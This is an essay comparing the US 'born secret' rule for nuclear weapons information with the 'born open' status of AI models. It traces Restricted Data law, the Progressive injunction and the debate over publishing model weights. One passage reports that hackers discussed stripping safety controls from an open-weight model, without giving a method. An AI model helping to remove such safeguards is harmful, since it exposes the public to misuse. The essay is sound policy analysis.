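# Open release of dual-use technology: "born secret", "born open" and powerful AI models

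## What "born secret" and "born open" mean

In the United States, nuclear weapons design and artificial intelligence (AI) have different legal defaults, which apply before any official has looked at the work. If a physics student works out a design for an atomic bomb alone, from library books, the design is secret information as soon as it exists. A computer science student who trains a powerful AI model is allowed to post it on the internet the same evening. These defaults apply even if the students have no government job, grant or security clearance.

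"Born secret" information, which officials also call "born classified", is secret by law from the moment it is created, no matter who creates it or what sources they use. "Born open" means free to circulate unless a government acts to restrict it. The distinction matters to the current debate over whether AI developers should publish their most powerful models for anyone to download. Companies, universities and open-source projects now produce most of the technology that has both civilian and military uses, so governments tend to encounter it after it has begun to spread. The rules Congress wrote for nuclear secrets may not suit this technology.

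### A rule for one subject

American law applies the born-secret rule only to atomic energy. Congress wrote the rule into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, kept it in the Act of 1954, and named the category Restricted Data. The definition, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry reproduces, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. The U.S. Code defines "design" broadly to include plans and drawings, the information in them, and the research data behind that information, so a sketch on notepaper can qualify as readily as an official blueprint.

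Information can be Restricted Data without an official deciding that it is and without the government owning it. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American classification practice, treats these as the two features that make the category unique. The Act forbids passing a bomb design to people without authorization, but not thinking one up, and Quist notes that an inventor without a clearance could lose the right to possess the invention. He also notes that Congress never described Restricted Data as "classified" in the Act; readers infer that it is from the provisions for declassifying it.

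The claim that such data are immediately secret needs a qualification. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine in writing whether information is Restricted Data if private persons in the United States generated it outside a government contract. Neither official may delegate the task. This is hard to reconcile with the doctrine, because on Quist's reading of the Act, information is Restricted Data if it meets the definition, and officials can only remove it from that category, not add it. In practice, though, the student with the bomb design could not be certain of its status until one of the two officials had made a written determination.

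### Two senses of "born open"

Almost all other knowledge starts out free. "Born open" is not a statutory term, but Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, come close to it when they write that ordinary classified information is "born in the open" and becomes secret only through a deliberate act of government. In this legal sense the notion is well established. The governing text is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations still implement. An official may classify information under the order only if four things are true:

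- The official holds what the order terms original classification authority, meaning the power to classify something for the first time.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had it produced, or controls it.
- The information belongs to one of eight listed categories, among them weapons systems, intelligence methods and cryptology.
- The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

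Plans for a naval operation, for example, are classified because an authorized official decided they should be. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, the official must leave it unclassified. The official also may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, and must set a date or event at which the secrecy ends. The definition of Restricted Data includes no such date, and information stays in that category until someone removes it.

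For private inventors, the ownership condition matters most. Under this order, an official cannot classify a paper by an academic who has no government funding or contract, however alarming it is. Government contractors and grantees who produce something they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

"Born open" also has a looser, historical sense based on analogy. A technology is born open in this sense if it developed mainly outside government and its makers published much of what they learned. This is a matter of degree, and it gives no one any rights. AI is the usual example. Buchanan and Collins, two former White House officials, describe a decade in which the American private sector developed AI with little government direction or money, unlike past breakthroughs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasts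 AI with nuclear weapons, pointing out that AI development is spread across tens of firms and countries.

Nuclear physics is the clearest example of a field that was born open in the historical sense but born secret in the legal one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in a Berlin institute in December 1938, and laboratories in other countries soon confirmed the result. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that scientists had freely discovered the breakthrough behind the bomb over the preceding decades. Yet in 1946 Congress made the field's contents secret by default. Work can also be secret from the start without being born secret in law. A new radar may never leave a military laboratory, and officials may have decided in a classification guide, before the engineers began, that such results would be marked secret. To the engineers this feels much like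 working on something born secret, but the marking still comes from an official's decision and applies only to information that the government owns or controls.

The fact that AI was born open does not mean that it must legally stay open. Whether a government could now impose secrecy on a field that began in the open, and what the drawbacks would be, are separate questions that need their own evidence.

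### Secrets that companies keep and goods that need a licence

Proprietary secrecy is often confused with classification. It is secrecy that a company keeps for its own reasons and can end whenever it likes, and it includes trade secrets. An AI developer practises it by selling access to its model through a website while keeping the model's underlying files to itself. From outside, this may look like a state secret, since strangers cannot get the files in either case. But the developer can publish its files at any time, whereas someone who writes Restricted Data cannot lawfully publish it, even though it is their own work.

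An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technical information go to foreign countries or persons. It need not make anything secret at home. In January 2025, for instance, the Biden administration published a rule to control exports of advanced computing chips and of certain AI models that their developers had kept private. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the policy, stresses that the rule had a broad exclusion for publicly released models. Publishing a model therefore exempted it from the rule. By contrast, leaking classified information does not declassify it under the 2009 order.

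### Dual use

Export controls have traditionally relied on the idea of dual use. The older definition, which *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty* traces to the Cold War, covers technologies that can, with some adaptation, serve both military and civilian purposes. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) define dual use more broadly, as anything that people can use for good or misuse to cause harm. This suits the subject better because a criminal who misuses a virology method or an AI model may have no military connection. Dual-use technology here therefore means technology with both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses.

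Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, and that even the most lethal weapons often have civilian counterparts. One of their examples is outer space, where states that might want to limit anti-satellite weapons would have to limit technology that civilian life also depends on. Calling AI dual use is therefore accurate but gives policymakers little guidance.

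### Weights, and what it means to publish them

The main thing a developer publishes or withholds is the model's weights. These are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training, using a vast set of examples, until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its training data and code are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through a service the developer controls.

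Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, draw the line in the same place, based on how much control the developer keeps, and call the division "reductive, but useful". The developer of a closed model can, at least in theory, cut off a customer who misuses it. Once weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies, and a licence that forbids certain uses is hard to enforce and easy for a criminal to ignore. Intermediate forms of access include sharing weights only with vetted researchers and staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps, with time between them to look for harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a series of such tiers, with the level of access depending on demonstrated safety.

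GLM 5.2 is a current example of an open-weight model. *Model Panic*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours open models, reports that users can download GLM 5.2 free, retrain it and run it on their own machines with no lasting connection to any provider. The paper also reports that within weeks of the model's release, hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how to remove its safety controls.

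"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though people often use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition for software, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and redistribute the product. Frank's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* ranks the Initiative's definition for AI among the strictest. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.2, for example, are public, but an analysis at Lawfare finds that its licence breaks several clauses of the software definition because it excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbids certain purposes. Weights also differ from ordinary source code in that they are closer to a finished product, while a programmer can read source code to see how a program works. A researcher who wants to know how a bias got into a model, for example, needs the training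 data as well as the weights, and most open-weight developers do not release that data.

Disputes over publishing weights are usually about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and published knowledge already make possible. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, built its report on open weights around this idea. The agency also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another, a point that advocates of release sometimes leave out.

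### Three questions to ask of any technology

Because the term "dual use" does so little to distinguish technologies, it helps to ask three more specific questions: who creates the technology, what its status is on the first day, and what a state could still deny to others once the knowledge is out. The last question concerns excludable inputs, which are things a technology requires and a state can withhold, such as enriched uranium or advanced chips. OpenAI's paper on AI and international security covers similar properties, including the resources that determine who can keep up and the ways a technology spreads, which affect how fast an advantage erodes.

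A warhead design normally comes from a state weapons laboratory, although an outsider can sometimes produce one on paper. The design is secret from the start. If it leaks, a state can still deny access to the fissile material needed to build the weapon. *Open-Source Nukes* (Muth, 2025) ranks the scarcity and careful custody of that material above secrecy as the main safeguard against nuclear use. Muth describes this as a minority view, but one can reject his ranking and still accept that secrecy is not the only barrier.

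Whether an encryption algorithm starts out secret or open depends on who creates it. Government agencies, academics and companies all design ciphers. The 2009 order allows officials to classify cryptology, so an agency's own cipher can be secret from early on. The order doesn't apply to a mathematician who invents a cipher without government involvement, so the mathematician can publish it. After publication, it is very hard to deny anyone use of the algorithm, because an ordinary computer can run it.

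Companies build most powerful language models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says the people who build and test the most capable ones are "almost entirely outside government". When a model is new, no official has classified it, and the developer chooses whether to publish it or keep it as a proprietary secret. A possible exception is a model whose weights would let the public retrieve nuclear weapons information. Zhang and Henderson suggest that such weights might themselves be born secret, which would put the computer science student in the opening example in the same position as the physics student.

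Chips are the main ingredient of AI that a state can deny to others. The IFP makes this point about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that relied on processors from the American firm Nvidia. But chips matter most during training, which is where AI models differ from warheads. Someone who downloads a warhead design still has to find the uranium, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights gets the product of all the computing that went into them. According to the NTIA, adapting a finished model takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one. The largest models still tend to need data-centre hardware to run, which gives governments some control over their use, but governments have almost no control over a model small enough to run on a laptop.

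## How nuclear information became secret by default

### The physicists' silence

Physicists themselves were the first to keep nuclear physics secret. In February and March 1939, experiments indicated that a uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons when it splits. Each neutron might split another nucleus, so a chain reaction and an extremely powerful bomb looked possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at Columbia University, feared that Nazi Germany would build such a bomb first and began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the scheme they discussed. Physicists would submit papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery, and the journals would delay printing them. The editors of the major journals agreed, but the plan failed in 1939, partly because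 of trouble communicating with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, and partly because some American physicists saw no need for it.

At a meeting of the federal uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary, since the government would do nothing. That June, eighteen months before the United States entered the war, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee at the National Research Council to review fission papers before publication. This committee sent sensitive papers only to a small number of researchers, and the authors could expect to publish later under the original date.

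One unpublished measurement suggests that the silence mattered. It showed that carbon absorbs few neutrons, so graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it for key experiments. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Nobody can prove this, but secrecy could plausibly have helped, because the Germans had no published figure to check theirs against.

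The silence about fission research was incomplete, and it also alerted a Soviet physicist to the secrecy. A Princeton physicist withheld a paper on how to make the element now called plutonium, but shortly afterwards a journal printed a Berkeley paper that contained a clue to the same idea, and the British embassy protested. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), drawing on the work of the historian David Holloway, recounts that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through American and British journals in early 1942 and found nothing on fission. He noticed that Enrico Fermi, Szilard and other leading physicists had stopped publishing, concluded that the Americans had made the research secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a uranium bomb. Igor Kurchatov agreed to lead a Soviet bomb project that October.

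### Wartime secrecy and its critics

In 1942 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, replaced this voluntary system with a military one. Everything about the project was secret, including its existence, and only about twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of it. The main method was compartmentalization, under which people learned only what their own tasks required. Quist traces this practice to the civilian scientists who ran defence research before the Army took over, and who adopted it to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets.

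Compartmentalization slowed the work. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that it had kept American scientists from realizing in 1940 that they could separate enough light uranium for a bomb. British scientists, who could combine their findings more freely, reached that conclusion and passed it on in 1941. Szilard thought that without the delay, the United States might have had a bomb before the invasion of Europe. He was a bitter critic of the system, so his estimate deserves some caution, but Quist also accepts that compartmentalization significantly delayed progress at least once.

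Within days of the attack on Hiroshima, officials released a general account of the bomb project, known as the Smyth Report. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* sets out the rules for what the report could include. One of them was in effect a test of how long a secret would last. It allowed a fact that had a bearing on bomb production if fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

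Scientists who advised the Army on declassification took a similar view. In November 1945 a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman reported that it did not believe concealing scientific information could help national security in the long term. The committee saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would disastrously weaken the country in perhaps twenty. In August 1946, after Congress had passed a law that kept almost everything secret, the project's senior reviewers added that the facts of nature "cannot long be kept as classified information".

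### What Congress wrote in 1946

Congress had started from a much more open position. The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 promised free circulation of basic scientific information. It would have let a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, restrict only "related technical information", meaning the processes and techniques for achieving a result.

The bill changed because McMahon's committee could not find a workable line between science and technique, and because news broke in early 1946 of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. The committee also worried that existing law was too weak. Secretary of War Robert Patterson testified that the Espionage Act did not forbid people to pass on militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered. By April the committee had retitled the relevant section from "Dissemination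 of Information" to "Control of Information" and had invented the category of Restricted Data.

The 1946 definition covered almost the same information as the present one, and excluded only data that the Commission decided it could publish without harming the common defence and security. Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, explained the choice in a study that the House Committee on Government Operations printed with its report. He wrote that all of this information was already secret under wartime rules, and the definition simply reflected that. Officials therefore had to search hundreds of thousands of documents for what was harmless, rather than for what was dangerous.

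The Commission took more than a year to release any substantial amount of information. In August 1948 it opened most basic research in the physical and biological sciences. But it kept secret anything involving weapons, the fission process or the properties of elements above atomic number 90, which ruled out open work on uranium, plutonium or reactors.

The senators who wrote the law did not expect the secrecy to last for ever. Their report on the bill said that other nations could and would discover the same secrets, since these were largely secrets of nature, and that the protection would grow "weaker day by day". In their view, secrecy would give the United States a temporary lead that only vigorous research could preserve.

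### The 1954 Act and the ways out of secrecy

By 1953 American companies wanted to build nuclear reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Congress replaced the 1946 Act with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still the basis of the law. The new Act kept the born-secret rule and added the word "design" to the weapons part of the definition. It also made it easier to remove information from the category.

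Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect defence and security. A cautious official could almost never be sure of that, because nearly any technical fact might help an adversary a little. The 1954 Act allows release if publication would not create "undue risk", so officials can weigh the danger against the benefits. Quist credits this and other changes in the Act with the eventual release of much atomic-energy information.

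Information can also leave the category without becoming public. The Commission and the Department of Defense could jointly move data on the military use of nuclear weapons into a category now called Formerly Restricted Data. This information is still secret, but military personnel can see it with ordinary military clearances. A similar arrangement with the Director of Central Intelligence covers information about other countries' nuclear programmes. The Department of Energy has since taken over the Commission's role in these decisions.

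Once the Commission had opened a whole subject, new findings in that subject were not born secret. The Commission's general manager told Congress this in 1956, in reply to critics who thought every atomic idea needed clearance. The assurance is weaker today because a 1998 Department of Energy regulation allows officials to treat newly generated information in an opened subject as Restricted Data if it has not spread widely.

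### Penalties and injunctions

The Act's penalty for disclosing Restricted Data depends largely on the person's state of mind. According to the provisions in force in 1980, as printed by the House Committee on Government Operations, anyone who passed on the data intending to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation faced up to life in prison. Someone who only had "reason to believe" that the data would be used in one of those ways faced up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. People with official access, such as government scientists, could be fined up to $2,500 for knowingly giving the data to an unauthorized person, even without proof of a harmful purpose. Department of Energy witnesses said that merely possessing Restricted Data was not a crime.

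These requirements make it hard to convict an outsider who publishes for political or educational reasons. In 1980, Justice Department and FBI officials told Congress that they had little hope of convicting private citizens under the Act, because a jury would have to find the necessary intent or belief beyond reasonable doubt.

If officials judge that someone is about to violate the Act, the Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction, an order that forbids the disclosure in advance. The government must still show a judge that a violation is coming, but it does not need to persuade a jury. However, an order against publication is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional.

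### Did Congress mean to cover private ideas?

The definition refers to "all data" and does not mention who produced them. It is much less clear whether Congress meant to include data produced by a private citizen with no government connection. This question also matters for AI models that can produce weapons information, because private companies build most of these models.

Hewlett found that the Atomic Energy Commission adopted the born-secret idea as a working assumption but almost never used the term. In 1947 the Attorney General advised the Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover private work. He admitted that this reading had difficulties and suggested an amendment to make clear that the source of the information did not matter. The Commission forwarded his letter to Congress, which took no action.

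For more than a decade the Commission avoided the problem by keeping nearly all sensitive work under its own contracts and permits. Then private companies became interested in the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Commission feared that centrifuges would let countries make bomb material cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. In 1964 its staff drafted a regulation for what they came to call "Private Restricted Data" and stated openly for the first time that the Act covered people who had never taken part in a government programme.

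The draft met objections at once. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, argued that control over private research would have been a drastic step that he would have expected Congress to mention explicitly. The Commission's expert conceded that Barrett's arguments had "substantial merit", but replied that Congress had written the law in 1946 amid intense public concern to protect the secret of the bomb. The New York City Bar Association pointed out that the hearings and reports on both Acts did not address the question, and called the wording of the definition "fragile support" for so large a limit on private rights. After five years of redrafting, the Commission gave up and went back to negotiating contracts with individual companies.

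Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the committee reprinted, went further than Barrett. She found considerable evidence that Congress thought of Restricted Data as information the government owned and controlled. She also argued that courts should not read an ambiguous law as authorizing something of doubtful constitutionality. Patterson's testimony is the best evidence against this view, because it shows that at least one senior official had told the senators about private discoveries. On balance, Congress seems to have chosen words broad enough to cover private ideas without directly deciding to cover them.

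In practice the doctrine has depended mostly on people doing what officials ask. Quist reports that in 1950, at the Commission's request, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their centrifuge research when the Commission asked them to. A Secretary of Energy first made the written determination now required for private information only in June 2001. It concerned a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

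### A student's bomb

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton University, used public sources to design a plutonium bomb on paper for a course project supervised by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Phillips, whom the press called the "A-Bomb Kid", wanted to show that a terrorist group could do the same.

On the broad reading of the Act, Phillips's design was born secret, but the law did not stop him from producing it, since it restricts only disclosure. His work is weaker evidence about whether he could have made a working bomb. He had no plutonium, and nobody built the device, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Even a plausible paper design would need more work to become a reliable weapon.

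A Harvard student, Dmitri Rotow, exposed a different weakness two years later. He found a document on nuclear weapon design in the public library at Los Alamos, where the United States had developed the first atomic bombs, and wrote a paper based on it. The Department of Energy classified the paper. In 1979 he returned to the library for the American Civil Liberties Union and copied another weapons document, which officials had declassified by mistake. Representative Paul McCloskey described these events in his additional views to a House Committee on Government Operations report, and argued that the law was no longer adequate if amateurs could assemble such papers from documents in public libraries. A defender of the law could reply that the problem in Rotow's case was careless declassification, which officials can correct, and that the case is weak evidence of what a student could do without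 the government's mistakes.

### United States v. The Progressive

The most important test of the born-secret doctrine came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. On February 27 the Department of Energy received a copy and a request to check its technical accuracy. Department reviewers decided parts of it were Restricted Data, and officials offered to help rewrite those parts so the magazine could publish the rest. The editors refused. On March 9 the Justice Department obtained a temporary order against publication, and on March 26 Judge Robert Warren replaced it with a preliminary injunction.

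The government argued that much of Morland's information had never appeared in public, and that it could restrict even information from public sources if someone combined it in a way that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. It did not argue that he had stolen secrets or had access to classified documents. A reader who finds ten scattered facts about a weapon may not know which ones matter or how they fit together, but could learn this from an article that selects and connects the right ones.

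The magazine replied that Morland had used only information that any diligent person could find. It cited a 1945 appeals court case about a man who had compiled reports for Germany on the American aircraft industry from magazines, catalogues and conversations, all lawfully open to anyone who sought them out. The magazine also argued that the Act was far too broad, since it banned discussion of an entire subject unless officials had cleared it, and that ordinary people could not know what officials had cleared.

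Warren sided with the government. He found that the article contained ideas vital to the bomb's operation that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to pick out the relevant information. He wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized nation avoid unproductive approaches and get a weapon sooner.

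Warren then had to overcome the presumption against prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. He considered that case different because the Papers were mainly historical and more likely to embarrass the government than to endanger the country. This time there was also a law authorizing injunctions, which some justices had found lacking in 1971. Warren compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had long suggested a government could suppress. If he had to choose between the right to life and the freedom of the press, he would protect life first. He saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

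The weak point in this reasoning is the link between publication and harm. Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case required that publication "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren found only that the article "could possibly" speed up another country's work, which would take years of industrial effort anyway. Cheh objected that making something easier for people is different from causing them to do it, and that a rule against helpful information would have no clear limit and might cover the formula for napalm or instructions for a petrol bomb. The best defence of Warren is that the Court's test suits harms that arrive quickly, while a faster route to the hydrogen bomb would do damage that no court could later undo.

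The case ended before a higher court could settle this. The appeals court heard arguments on September 13. Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, had put substantially the same information in a letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. The government obtained an order to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing the letter, but on September 16 the *Madison Press Connection* published it. The government dropped its case the next day because the information was already public.

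Hansen's letter is weaker evidence against the government than it seems. He was a second amateur who had reached much the same place as Morland, but he wrote five months after the injunction, when the lawsuit had already revealed that Morland was close to something important. Government affidavits had even confirmed in public that Morland's article described the basic principles of the weapon correctly. Several weapons scientists complained that these statements were a serious breach of security, because the usual policy was to say nothing about such articles. A government that goes to court to protect a secret risks confirming that it is one, much as Flyorov had learned where to look from the silence of American journals.

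The case left the main legal questions open. No appeals court reviewed Warren's decision, so its value as a precedent is uncertain. He held that the Act was not too vague or broad and that "communicating" data includes publishing them in a magazine, but he did not rule directly on the born-secret doctrine. No court decided whether Congress meant the Act to cover private work. In the settlement of September 1980, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone, and the court released about 95 percent of the sealed evidence. The magazine was left with legal expenses of about $250,000.

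The Department of Energy told Congress that the law had worked, since two courts had enforced it, and that the information had become public only through bad luck. McCloskey replied that the law had suppressed nothing. Under his questioning, a Department lawyer accepted that the threat of the law "may very well be" more important than the law itself. If so, the doctrine is most likely to deter people with something to lose, such as government scientists, and least likely to deter a determined outsider.

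### What secrecy achieved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. The born-secret rule could not have stopped him, because the information was already secret and he had permission to see it. Critics of secrecy often cite the Soviet test as proof that secrecy failed. The test shows that the government failed to guard its secrets, but it provides little evidence of how long a country without spies would have needed to build a bomb.

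Other evidence suggests that secrecy can slow a rival down, including the German mistake over graphite and the effects of later declassification. Between 1955 and 1978 the government declassified a great deal of nuclear information, partly to promote civilian nuclear power. According to Quist, some of this information helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected, and India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the concern. In 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy power to control some of the information that had already been declassified. Quist does not say how much time any country saved, so this evidence supports the claim that secrecy causes delay but does not show how long the delay is.

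The delay also does harm at home. In the 1950s engineers and lawyers told Congress that the born-secret rule was holding back the civilian nuclear industry. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, said that outsiders were afraid to publish original ideas because they could not tell what officials had declassified. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, complained that only a favoured few could learn the state of reactor technology and therefore improve it. The Commission denied that its rules had been a hindrance. Both men had professional reasons to want fewer restrictions, but Szilard had made a similar complaint about compartmentalization during the war.

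### Secrecy or control of materials

Muth's argument that custody of fissile material is a better safeguard than secrecy fits the student cases. Phillips could work out a design in a university library, but he could not get plutonium there. The argument also fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which set up inspections to stop countries from diverting nuclear material to weapons. The House Committee on Government Operations observed that the treaty was in effect a concession that atomic know-how was already public. Materials are easier to control than ideas because inspectors can count and weigh them, and because stealing them leaves the owner with less.

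The best reply is that a country can make its own fissile material if it knows how. Restricted Data covers the production of that material as well as the design of weapons, and some of the most important secrets have concerned production. The graphite measurement dealt with reactors, the rules proposed in the 1960s with centrifuges, and the 2001 ruling with laser isotope separation. If such methods became cheap, easy to hide and widely understood, guards and inspectors would have far more places to watch. Secrecy about production therefore helps to keep the material scarce.

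Design secrets may also matter more for countries that already have fissile material. Warren worried about a nation that wanted to move on to a hydrogen bomb, and custody of American uranium would not slow such a nation down. Some specialists at the time thought this concern came too late, because they believed the damage was done once a country had an atomic bomb.

Muth's argument therefore applies best to terrorists and other small groups, who could not produce their own material and would have to steal or buy it, and less well to a state with its own laboratories and factories. Even against such a state, secrecy works only if other countries keep the same secrets. When American companies asked to work on the gas centrifuge in 1960, the Commission could not simply turn them down, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the research that made the machine attractive.

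## How dual-use research moved from governments to companies, universities and open-source projects

American companies asked to work on the gas centrifuge in 1960, before private dual-use research was common. The federal government paid for most of the country's research then, and its contracts let officials control much of the results. Companies now pay for most research, and what they develop with their own money usually falls outside the ordinary classification system, however dangerous it is.

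### Who pays for research

Federal funding of research and development peaked as a share of the economy in 1964, according to NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), a brief from the National Science Foundation's statistics centre. That year the federal government provided 67 percent of the national total and business 31 percent. Business took the lead in 1980, and by 2022 it provided 75 percent and the federal government 18 percent. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) estimates a similar split for 2024, with $592 billion from business and $148 billion from the federal government, in 2017 dollars. Some companies tightened what they report as research in 2023, so the newest figures are not strictly comparable with older ones, but the effect is small compared with the overall shift.

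These totals make the government's role look smaller than it is. About two-thirds of the money goes to experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products. In basic research, the federal government was still the largest funder in 2024, with 40 percent against 34 percent from business, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). A discovery like nuclear fission would come from basic research, so the government may well fund the next one. But the government would not necessarily control that discovery, because much of its research money goes to universities, which usually publish their results.

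Federal funding for research, excluding development, grew from $78 billion in 2010 to $85 billion in 2022. NCSES found that the federal share still fell from 45 to 34 percent because business funding grew faster.

The totals cover all research, so they are only a rough guide to dual-use technology. But businesses also spend heavily in the fields that most concern security officials. The National Science Board reports that American businesses spent $302 billion on software research and development in 2023, $136 billion on biotechnology and $65 billion on AI. Federal agencies committed $194 billion to research and development in all fields combined in the 2024 fiscal year.

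The United States also accounts for a smaller share of the world's research than it did when Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act. It funded as much as 69 percent of it after the Second World War and about 31 percent in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding and Performance*. China probably overtook it in 2024. A secrecy law that covered every laboratory in the United States would leave out more than two-thirds of the world's research.

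### Who builds AI models and owns the computers

The shift is more extreme in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, counts notable models using a list compiled by the research organization Epoch AI. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies produced 87, companies and universities jointly produced five, and a university alone produced one. The survey classes the remaining two as "other" and has no separate category for governments. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba together produced 42 of the models. Epoch AI picks models by hand, for reasons such as technical advances or frequent citation, so the list is incomplete and would not include a secret model in a military laboratory.

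Ownership of computing power has also shifted toward companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 large AI computing systems that began operating between 2019 and 2025. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with about 28,000 AI chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. Over the same period, companies' share of total performance rose from about 40 to about 80 percent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, but Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative.

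Governments also fell behind the private sector in computing power, even though their own capacity grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of public-sector systems grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private systems grew 2.7-fold.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, which warns that its ownership data is incomplete. Companies also own the largest data centers, though Epoch AI's rankings differ on which site is the largest. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in first place, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Another Epoch AI page ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 first.

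The owner of a data centre is not always its user. Anthropic, for example, uses the original Colossus, which now belongs to SpaceXAI. A government or a university can also rent computing power from a company, so the ownership figures make their access look more limited than it is. But renters have to accept the owner's price and terms, which the scientists at Oak Ridge did not have to do.

### Why the work moved

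Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism and security, argues in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* that governments themselves released much of the technology. She traces the internet to ARPANET, a network funded by the US government, and credits NASA and the Air Force with driving microprocessor development. In her account, public money paid for most of this research between the 1960s and the 1980s, and the government deliberately began to share the results around 1993. Her claim that "virtually all" of today's major technological changes began this way is hard to verify, but her examples show that the move to the private sector was partly government policy.

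Civilian markets then grew far larger than military ones. A defence ministry might buy thousands of advanced chips for its weapons, while consumers buy billions of phones and computers. A company with civilian customers can therefore spend more on its next product than a ministry could justify, and has little reason to accept government restrictions in exchange for a contract. Epoch AI likewise attributes the growth of private computing clusters to AI's rising economic importance.

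Computing also became cheaper per unit. According to figures from Pilz and colleagues, the performance of leading AI systems grew about 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost about 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought roughly 30 percent more computing each year. This let students run experiments that had once needed a national laboratory, but frontier developers spent the savings, and much more, on larger systems. Universities could still take part in the field but lost the ability to build its biggest models.

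Researchers' habits also mattered. Scientists build careers on published work, as Szilard recognized in his 1939 scheme, so companies that wanted to hire AI academics had a strong incentive to let them keep publishing. Programmers were similarly used to sharing code, which let newcomers start from working software. Stanford HAI counts 5.6 million open-source AI projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and reports that uploads to Hugging Face, a similar site for models and datasets, have tripled since 2023.

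### The transformer

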